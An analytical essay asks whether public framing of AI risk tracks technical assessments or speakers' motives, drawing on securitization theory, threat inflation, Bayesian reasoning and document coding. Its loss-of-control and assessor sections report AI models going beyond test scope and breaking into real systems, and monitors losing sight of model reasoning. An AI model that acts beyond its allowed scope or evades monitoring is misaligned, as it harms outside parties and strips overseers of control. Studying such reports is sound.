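# Does Public Framing of AI Risk Follow Technical Assessment or Political Motives?

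## What it means for a frame to follow the evidence

Public framing of AI risk is the way governments, armed forces, companies, funders and journalists describe what artificial intelligence might do, to whom, and what anyone should do about it. Some officials treat AI as a weapon that a rival state may get first. Some researchers treat it as a danger to the whole species, and some investors treat it as an economic opportunity that nervous regulators could spoil. Scholars of international relations have studied such disagreements for decades, mostly about war, terrorism and the environment. Their theory of how an issue becomes a security issue and their research on exaggerated threats both bear on AI.

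### One warning, two descriptions

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were rushing to build a superintelligence able to improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". He added that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is out. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that several researchers backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

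Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, described the same post as part of a "doom loop". According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he grouped the fear of extinction with fears of mass unemployment, data centers and change in general. He said that the free market, together with cooperation between industry and government, could mitigate the harms. Martindale's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026) lists President Trump, the Chinese authorities and the chief executive of Nvidia among those who dismissed that month's warnings as fearmongering.

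A frame is a way of describing an issue that identifies the problem, who or what causes it, and what should be done. Coxon framed the problem as extinction, caused by a race between companies. Michael argued that the problem is largely the fear itself, and that the remedy is to carry on with some coordination. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) found the same link between diagnosis and remedy in three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wants development halted or strictly regulated worldwide. The investor Marc Andreessen expects abundance and wants regulators not to interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on harm to marginalised communities and wants them to have the power to refuse a harmful system.

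A technical risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, reached by stated methods such as model testing, incident data, expert surveys or forecasts. Hubinger gave a probability of 10 percent but no method for reaching it, so for now it counts as one informed person's estimate. Michael didn't give a number.

A motive is an interest that a speaker serves by describing the risk in a particular way, and both sides here have obvious ones. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Michael runs the Pentagon's drive to adopt AI faster. He also helped lead the failed negotiations with Anthropic over safeguards on military use, after which the Pentagon declared the company a threat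 to the US supply chain and Anthropic sued. None of this makes either man insincere. Framing is motivated, in the sense used here, when a speaker would describe the risk the same way whatever the evidence showed, because that description serves an interest. Many speakers have an interest, so showing that their framing is motivated also requires proof that the interest leads them to ignore evidence.

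### Securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of the Copenhagen School, set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization is presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. Buzan and Wæver later defined it in terms of a shared understanding within a political community "to treat something as an existential threat to a valued referent object" (quoted in Stritzel 2007).

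*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists the parts of securitization, and the September dispute has an example of each. A securitizing actor (Coxon) presents something (self-improving superintelligence) as an existential threat to a referent object, the thing to be protected (humanity). The threat is used to justify extraordinary measures that go beyond ordinary politics, such as a general slowdown of AI development, which several industry leaders were requesting at the time. An audience then accepts or rejects the case for those measures.

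An issue leaves normal bargaining only once the audience agrees; until then, there is only what the theory calls a securitizing move. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes a scale with three positions: non-political issues, which most political actors ignore; politicized issues, which governments handle under ordinary rules and in open debate; and securitized issues, which fall outside those rules because they are labeled urgent and existential threats. On this account, Coxon made a securitizing move that received more than 150 million views, and a Pentagon official with some power over the measures rejected it.

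Most studies of securitization concern states. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) extended the theory to threats on a larger scale than one state or nation. In the form that matters for AI, macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing to be protected is humanity rather than one state. National and humanity-wide securitization can coexist, but protecting a nation from its rivals favours secrecy and speed, while protecting everyone favours mutual restraint. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why appeals on behalf of humanity so often fail. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, identifies consensus or rivalry among the great powers as the central factor. A later paper on the atomic bomb, introduced in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, adds that people at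 the time disagreed about whether nuclear weapons were an existential threat at all.

If great-power rivalry decides whether such appeals succeed, their success or failure is poor evidence about the danger. Audiences can reject a true warning because a rival is arming, or accept a false one out of fear.

The founders of the theory built this in deliberately. Floyd, in *Security and the Environment*, quotes their statement that they "do not try to peek behind this" to decide whether something is really a threat. They argued that doing so would turn their approach into a theory of perceptions and misperceptions. Their choice lets a researcher trace how talk of danger changes policy without first settling whether the danger exists, which for AI would take a long time. But the theory then describes justified and baseless alarms in the same terms, so it doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

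Floyd also objects that the theory leaves out why people securitize, and proposes comparing the speaker's words with what the speaker then does. If the actions match the rhetoric, the speaker probably meant to protect the thing named; otherwise the speaker probably gained something else, such as continued funding or a reason to exist. Floyd's main case is the Clinton administrations, which called environmental decline a threat to American security but did not act accordingly. Floyd concludes that the administrations themselves were the beneficiaries. The comparison is useful, but a mismatch can have other causes, such as a hostile legislature, a lack of money or incompetence. Even a perfect match shows only that the speaker was sincere, since a government can in good faith spend heavily against a danger that does not exist.

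### Threat inflation, and playing a threat down

Thrall and Cramer, in an edited volume on American foreign policy, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to raise more concern about a threat, in scope and urgency, than "disinterested analysis would justify". This definition uses disinterested analysis as an outside standard, so it can distinguish justified alarms from unjustified ones, which securitization theory cannot.

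Evidence that a threat was exaggerated does not show why. Thrall and Cramer compare four competing explanations: realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism. The psychological explanation matters for judging motives because officials may exaggerate a danger they have honestly misjudged. A Cato Institute chapter favours domestic politics. It argues that the benefits of an expansive foreign policy go to a few organised groups, which then promote the threats that sustain it, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else.

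*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) gives four criteria by which an outside observer can recognise threat inflation. Meeting any one of them is enough, and the paper finds all four in the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq in 2003.

1. The claims go beyond the range that disinterested experts would credit as plausible. Officials portrayed Saddam Hussein as impossible to deter, although a US intelligence estimate of October 2002 had concluded that he was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked with weapons of mass destruction.
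2. The speaker makes worst-case assertions on many questions that have little to do with each other. Hussein's temperament, his ties to al-Qaeda, his nuclear program and his chemical weapons are separate matters of fact, and a neutral analyst would be unlikely to find the worst answer on every one.
3. The speaker applies a double standard to evidence, accepting whatever supports the worst case and discounting the rest.
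4. The reasoning is circular. Hussein's hostile intentions served as evidence that he had the weapons, and the weapons served as evidence of his intentions.

The opposite fault is playing down a threat, which means creating less concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. It is just as real, though there is no comparable literature on it. The Iraq case contains examples of both faults, and both served the same policy. Kaufmann notes that the officials who exaggerated the danger from Hussein also dismissed the dangers of the war, promising a short and cheap occupation.

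With little adjustment, Kaufmann's criteria for threat inflation can also identify threats being played down. A speaker plays a threat down by putting it below the lowest level that disinterested experts find plausible, or by giving best-case answers across unrelated questions. A speaker can also apply a double standard by demanding proof of harm but accepting safety without proof. A circular argument might be that the warnings are marketing because the people who give them have something to sell, and that we know they are only selling because the warnings are baseless. Michael's remarks are relevant to the second criterion because he mentioned job losses, extinction and opposition to data centers together, though they are separate questions. However, that criterion requires a consistent pattern, which one conference speech does not establish.

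The first criterion is the hard one to apply to AI. Expert opinion varies so widely that only an extreme claim falls outside its range, and many of the best-informed experts work for the companies whose claims are in dispute.

### What "follow" means

A frame follows the evidence if it changes when the evidence changes and would have been different had the evidence been different. The second condition is needed because the first can be met by coincidence. For example, a government may change its language in the same month as a striking test result because it lost an election that month. A frame can also follow the evidence without changing, as when a speaker repeats one message for years because the evidence has stayed the same.

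The encryption scare of December 2026 shows how the two conditions apply. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that on December 2 the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to new encryption, starting at once, because of what AI companies had told it in private. The same day, the agency and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages confused even security experts, but they are compatible, because the first concerns how soon to replace the encryption and the second concerns whether attackers are already breaking it. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The call for speed plausibly meets both conditions, since it came after a specific discovery and the agency would otherwise have had little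 reason to issue it that week. It is less clear that an unnamed US official's assurance that "the world is not ending" followed the evidence in the same way. Bitcoin had plunged, and an official who wanted to prevent a panic would have said something similar in a fairly wide range of circumstances.

### How much a statement should move a listener

The likelihood ratio precisely distinguishes a frame that follows the evidence from one that follows motives. It is the probability that a speaker would make a statement if the claimed risk is real, divided by the probability that they would make it if the risk is not real. By Bayes' rule, a listener's odds that the risk is real after hearing the statement equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A speaker would offer a purely motivated frame in either case, so its ratio is 1 and it should not change the listener's odds.

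Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener starts with a 20 percent probability that some risk is real, or odds of 1 to 4. A speaker who profits from alarm warns with probability 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.8 if it is not. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so the warning raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.28 and the probability to about 22 percent. Another speaker, who stands to lose by warning, does so with probability 0.5 if the risk is real and 0.05 if it is not. The ratio is now 10, so this warning raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.5 and the probability to about 71 percent. The same arithmetic applies to reassurance.

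| Statement and speaker | Probability if risk is real | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, speaker gains by it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 22% |
| Warning, speaker loses by it | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | about 71% |
| Reassurance, speaker gains by it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | about 18% |
| Reassurance, speaker loses by it | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 2% |

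A warning from someone who benefits from giving it barely raises a listener's confidence in the risk, but it doesn't lower it, so showing a motive does not refute the claim. A claim can serve the speaker's interests and still be true, as when a locksmith warns of burglary in a town that has burglars. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) examines American politicians' appeals to fear, and one of its two examples is climate change, a well-established danger however politicians use it. A motive would make a warning evidence against the risk only if the speaker were more likely to warn when the risk was absent. That could happen if, for example, a firm talked of godlike future machines because its present ones were poor, but a critic who alleges this has to show it.

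Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but how strongly his warning supports the risk depends on how well AI researchers' beliefs track the danger. If people in his circle would have become convinced whether or not the danger was real, the ratio falls back toward 1. A listener also can't simply multiply the ratios of everyone who agreed with him. Two independent warnings with a ratio of 10 each would raise the 20 percent estimate to about 96 percent, but colleagues who share data and eat lunch together are far from independent. Michael's position gives him reasons to be dismissive whether or not the risk is real, so his dismissal should lower the estimate only slightly, though those reasons can't show that he is wrong.

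Nobody can observe these probabilities directly for a real speaker. Seven tests give indirect evidence about them:

- Set a baseline, the range of technical assessments available on a given date, and compare the claim with it.
- Code the language of documents by fixed rules, to establish which frame a speaker uses and how often.
- Check whether the language changes when the evidence does, or when something else does.
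- Compare the stated reasons with the speaker's conduct.
- Look for costly signals, statements that a speaker who did not believe them would have reason to avoid.
- Trace who paid for the message and whether the money changed it.
- Score old warnings and old reassurances against what happened.

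## Setting the baseline: what technical assessments say

A public claim about AI can be too alarming or too reassuring only relative to a baseline, so the baseline must date from the same time as the claim.

"AI risk" is too broad to have a baseline. Michael's "doom loop" combined claims that rest on very different evidence, as do general warnings about "AI". The phrase needs to be split into claims that could each be true even if the others were false. Most of the public argument concerns five claims: that AI helps attackers break into computer networks, that it helps people make biological weapons, that people could lose control of AI systems, that it destroys jobs, and that it makes biased decisions and extends surveillance.

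For each claim, the reader records the best evidence and its date, the method behind it, and how much informed people disagree. The method matters because a "very low" risk rating is weaker when it rests on a survey of a few colleagues than on a repeated experiment. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development to be very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, agreed with that conclusion but called the evidence for it inadequate. METR pointed out that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff because the models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomy.

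More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February 2026. The countries at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series. The advisory panel had members nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The law blog Inside Privacy noted that they made no specific policy recommendations, which makes the report easier to use as a baseline. The experts also warned of an "evaluation gap". BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* explains that test scores don't reliably predict what a system does in real use, because some test material has leaked into training data and some tests cover only a narrow set of tasks. The report is a good baseline for a speech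 given in February 2026, but by December it is out of date on at least one of the five claims.

### Cyberattack

Evidence about hacking ability is the strongest of the five, because an attempted break-in either succeeds or fails and testers can repeat it. Much of it comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023.

In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network was small and weakly defended.

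The institute then built a harder one, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network with no deliberately planted way in and a security design that specialists had reviewed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI's Most Challenging Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

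The baseline should include the test conditions as well as the score. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. As Thesis9 noted, the result does not mean that anyone with the public version can use it to break into a real company.

A second assessor also found a large jump, but the newer model's success rates were well below its perfect score on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how well GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The newer model raised the success rate from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class.

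A reader can use these entries to judge a public statement by what was known on its date. In March 2026 an official could reasonably have said that no AI system had taken over even a small test network from start to finish, but by December that was false. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice was well within what the technical assessments supported, though a claim that every company network was now defenceless would have gone beyond them.

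### Biological misuse

The standard experiment here is an uplift trial. Researchers give one group an AI system and another only ordinary resources, set both the same tasks, and measure the difference in performance. The design is sound, but the results are published in less detail than the cyber results, partly because a full account of what helped could help an attacker.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company has strong biological safeguards because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The statement comes from an interested party and gives no effect size, so it supports little more than "some measured concern". The company's record on safeguards is mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),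 a security specialist's blog post about the 186-page report, describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, and revised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

AISI also tests chemical and biological capabilities, and has studied more than 30 advanced systems across its domains. But even a large uplift on laboratory tasks doesn't show whether someone could obtain the materials, do the practical work and avoid the police. A speaker who concludes from such an uplift that the model lets anyone make a weapon is relying on argument for the steps that the tests didn't measure.

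### Loss of control

The claim that people could lose control of AI systems covers a range of events, from a test that goes wrong to the end of human rule. The evidence is good for the less severe events.

In a test that AISI reported in August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because this was a hacking task with cyber safeguards off, the rate does not indicate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work. The incident does show that a current model can exceed its instructions and do harm outside the laboratory.

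AISI's view of whether anyone would notice a system misbehaving shifted within seven months. In May 2026 it concluded that existing oversight techniques largely worked well for the systems of the day, but listed more than twenty ways in which they could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions models that solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. A minister who said in June that oversight was working would have had the institute's support, but would need to qualify the claim now.

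None of this shows that current models are likely to cause a catastrophe. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its success in training the models to behave. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring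 was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A newspaper could truthfully headline that review "Independent evaluator agrees AI risk is low" or "Independent evaluator finds safety case inadequate". The reason for the agreement matters more than either headline, because a judgement based on limited capability has to be renewed with every new model as capability grows, while one based on proven safeguards would last longer. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

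### Extinction

Researchers have no repeatable tests or recorded incidents with which to assess the most extreme claim about AI risk. They have only opinions, some of them carefully collected.

The most quoted collection of technical assessments is a 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, uses it to argue that experts outside the AI companies worry as much as those inside. Its 1,580 respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead either to human extinction or to an equally lasting and drastic loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted research on AI safety to have a higher priority.

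The survey question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so someone who expects humanity to survive under the control of machines counts alongside someone who expects everybody to die. The result is often cited as "half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction", which is therefore not quite accurate. The figure also doesn't show how the rest of the answers were distributed, since it would be the same if nearly half the sample had put the chance at zero.

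The sample also has limits. Researchers who publish at conferences know how the systems work, but that gives them no special skill in forecasting wars, elections or government reactions, all of which affect the answer. They chose whether to reply, and those with strong views may have been more likely to. The survey also predates all the 2026 results described above. Alexander thinks a new survey would give higher numbers, which is plausible but only a guess. A good record on short-term forecasts would help only a little, since nobody can build a record of forecasting extinction.

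Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more widely. Alexander cites estimates of between 10 and 50 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; about 50 percent from Paul Christiano, for the period shortly after AI reaches human level; and about 80 percent from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and now runs an AI company, is not worried. These figures refer to different outcomes over different periods, so they aren't directly comparable.

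People who read the same test results can reach very different estimates of AI risk, partly because the results cover only some of what the estimates depend on. AI would permanently end human control only if AI systems became capable of it, they pursued aims that people would reject, and people failed to stop them in time. The probability of that outcome is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the ones before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that two researchers agree on 0.8 for capability. If one puts 0.5 on bad aims and 0.5 on a failure to stop them, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 percent. If the other puts 0.1 and 0.05 on those steps, the result is 0.4 percent, which is fifty times lower even though the two agree about every benchmark. The tests of 2026 bear mostly on the first probability. Incidents such as AISI's nine runs provide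 a little evidence about the second, and almost nothing measures the third.

A speaker who calls extinction certain or impossible is outside the range of informed opinion. Estimates between about 1 and 50 percent are within it, so this baseline cannot show whether a person who says 10 percent is following evidence or interest.

### Capability and its effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI is transformative. They expect its abilities to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive more slowly, because they think the pace of those effects depends mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They chart existing positions on two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking the obstacles to its effects seriously. They place many chief executives of AI companies high on the first axis and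 low on the second, and call this position technological determinism. They want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

This view is more specific than the label "sceptic" suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor already compared AI to electricity and the internet, both of which had large effects. The later piece treats AI automating AI research as a serious possibility, but doesn't assume that superintelligence would follow. It also describes a "growing chasm" between what AI does on tasks with checkable answers and what it does on open-ended ones. The three want a broad set of defences against AI risk, including alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and society's resilience, which they call the most neglected.

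Success at breaking into a test network can be checked, so the Zero Energy result fits their account well. But obstacles do not slow everyone equally. A hospital needs years of approvals, training and new software before AI changes how it works, while a criminal gang needs only a model and a target. Their argument is therefore stronger for jobs than for cyberattacks. The dispute over loss of control is about whether human institutions would still slow a system much more capable than the people running them, which no existing test can answer.

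The distinction between capability and effect matters most in practice for job loss. A benchmark can show that a model performs a task, but employers decide whether anyone loses a job as a result. The right evidence is a comparison of hiring, pay and employment records between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and even then people can dispute how much of any difference is due to interest rates or an ordinary downturn. An executive who predicts mass unemployment from test scores alone skips the stage that Kapoor and colleagues consider decisive.

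Bias and surveillance require a different kind of evidence. An auditor can check for bias by running a system on many cases and comparing its error rates between groups, and contracts and court files can establish who is watching whom. These harms concern systems already in use, so the main disputes are about their extent and how much unfairness or intrusion is acceptable. Saying that extinction would be worse doesn't reduce these harms, and citing them doesn't show that extinction is more likely.

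### The assessors have interests too

One could object that a baseline made by people with a stake in the results is only another frame. Laboratories test their own models, outside evaluators need the laboratories' permission, and governments decide what their institutes study.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and disclosed three in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The company could also choose how to interpret the incidents. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz reports that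 the company later backed away from the letter and that Amodei conceded it could have handled the matter better. Reassurance served the company's interest here, but a dramatic result may suit a laboratory in other settings, as when it describes a model as too powerful to release.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a client, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The October review, for example, was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or strike out any passage, though it did neither.

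Governments can influence the evidence without altering any results, by choosing which risks to study. AISI exists to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI, and it has detailed figures on hacking. A reader who judged danger by the amount of evidence would conclude that hacking matters more than unfair decisions about welfare or policing, but the difference in evidence may only reflect what officials chose to fund.

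People who doubt the warnings also have interests. LeCun runs a company, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out their position in a post announcing a new nonprofit to study the bottlenecks they consider neglected. These interests don't make them wrong, and METR's don't make it wrong either.

The usual reply is to give outsiders real access, let them publish, and use several of them. All three have helped. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for outside review improved the company's own count. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its internal risk team, and it has no veto over what they publish (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). AISI and Irregular both measured a large jump in hacking ability, using different tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*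 covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, which makes it less dependent on any one company's goodwill.

The limits showed within weeks, when METR studied under the new terms how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the disclosure that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help competitors. That may well be true, but the public still has to rely on METR's word. Having several assessors also helps less if they share friends, offices and assumptions, because their assessments are then not independent, just as the warnings of Coxon's colleagues were not.

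These problems affect some of the five claims more than others. It is hard to misreport whether a model took over a network when a government institute and a private firm both run tests, but a rating of "low" depends heavily on the judgment of whoever assigned it. The table is current as of early December 2026, and readers can update it by refilling the columns for a later date.

| Claim | Best evidence | Spread of expert views | Who assessed it | What would change it |
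|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can break into hardened networks unaided | 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy, safeguards off, no defenders | Narrow on capability, wider on real-world damage | AISI, Irregular, OpenAI | Tests against active defenders and with safeguards on |
| AI helps people make biological weapons | Uplift trials, with few public details | Moderate; practical steps disputed | Laboratories, AISI | Published trials covering practical laboratory work |
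| Current models could escape control and cause a catastrophe | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs; risk rated "low" | Moderate; agreement rests on limited capability | Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues, AISI | More capable models, weaker monitoring, or proven safeguards |
| AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment | Argument, and a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers | Very wide, from near zero to about 80 percent | AI Impacts; individual researchers | Evidence on the aims of highly capable systems and on whether people can correct them |
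| AI will destroy jobs on a large scale | Hiring, pay and employment records | Wide, mainly on speed | Economists, statistical offices | A lasting gap between exposed and unexposed occupations |
| AI makes biased decisions and extends surveillance | Audits of error rates, contracts, court files | Narrow on existence, wide on extent and acceptability | Auditors, courts, journalists | Audits of systems in use; disclosure of contracts |

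## Coding the language of official documents

Comparing an official claim with a baseline requires a fair record of what officials say. Almost any long strategy paper contains an alarming sentence, and usually a reassuring one too, so selected quotations can mislead. The standard remedy is coding, in which a coder reads every document under the same written rules, attaches labels (codes) to passages, and counts the labels.

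### The procedure

The researcher fixes the list of documents before seeing any results, using a rule that someone else could apply, such as every executive order that mentions AI. The researcher then writes a codebook that defines each code and gives examples. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement with a program for coding text, advises writing these instructions without reference to the texts that coders will read. At least two people then code the same passages without talking to each other. If they discuss the rules while coding, or settle doubtful cases by consensus, their agreement will look better than it is and won't show whether a stranger with the same codebook would produce the same data.

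Two coders will agree on some passages by chance, so a measure of their agreement has to correct for that. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised AI-written scenarios make distant policy risks feel close, two raters independently sorted 100 randomly drawn answers into two categories and agreed on 96. One rater put 9 answers in the rarer category and the other put 13. Two people assigning labels at random at those rates would agree on about 80 answers. The raters therefore reached about 16 of the 20 possible agreements above chance, for a corrected score of 0.80.

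Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call raw percent agreement "flawed in nearly all important respects" and recommend Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the codes bear no relation to the texts. In their example, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, from sure loser to likely winner, and alpha was 0.76. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* lists 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900 as minimum values a researcher might set, and the newspaper ratings would meet only the lowest of these.

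Coders classify passages such as one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It calls for action on the "most pressing security risks" of AI systems, including those involving biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers".

| Item in the codebook | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Threat | Security risks from AI in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure |
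| Thing protected | National security |
| Adversary | None named |
| Measure demanded | Address the risks; no exceptional power requested |

Two careful coders could disagree about even this short passage unless the codebook has a rule for critical infrastructure, which could be either a field in which the risk arises or one of the things under threat.

### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American "speech acts" from government bodies, technical and scientific groups, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*) to distinguish two ways of talking about security. Threat language describes direct harm to something's survival, usually from an identifiable opponent, and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins and monitoring. Both differ from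 ordinary politics, in which people trade one good against another.

The researchers took an initial list of codes from securitization theory and added more after a first round of reading, for a total of 30. They published totals for nine: security (1,367), risk (1,135), control (659), militarization (575), regulation (457), protection (388), threat (383), impact (293) and adversary (255). They also counted how often two codes occurred together.

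| Code | Total | Together with "risk" | Together with "threat" | Together with "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1,367 | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| Control | 659 | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Militarization | 575 | 27 | 11 | 18 |
| Regulation | 457 | 66 | 7 | 1 |

"Risk" is about three times as common as "threat" overall, so a code with no special tie to either word would co-occur with them at a ratio of about three to one. For regulation the ratio is more than nine to one, which fits the idea that risk language goes with ordinary rule-making. For security it is 1.6 to one, so security leans towards "threat". Militarization is close to the expected ratio, which is surprising if military talk is supposed to be threat talk. It differs from regulation in how often it occurs with the adversary, 18 times compared with once. A named opponent seems to be a better marker of threat language than the word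 "threat".

Two government documents show the sharpest contrast. In the 2023 executive order, regulation accounts for 20.32 percent of all codings and militarization for 1.60 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounts for 3.34 percent and militarization for 10.67 percent, and the report mentions China 696 times. In the Congressional Research Service's 2020 report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, militarization accounts for 43.7 percent, though much of that may reflect the report's assigned subject.

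Most of the technical groups outside government presented humanity as what needed protection. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, refer to "catastrophic" risk and call for international governance. One exception is *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm. It presents the United States and the "free world" as under threat from rivals such as China. Overall, agencies tended to stress national security and technical groups tended to stress humanity, but this pattern has exceptions and the sample is small.

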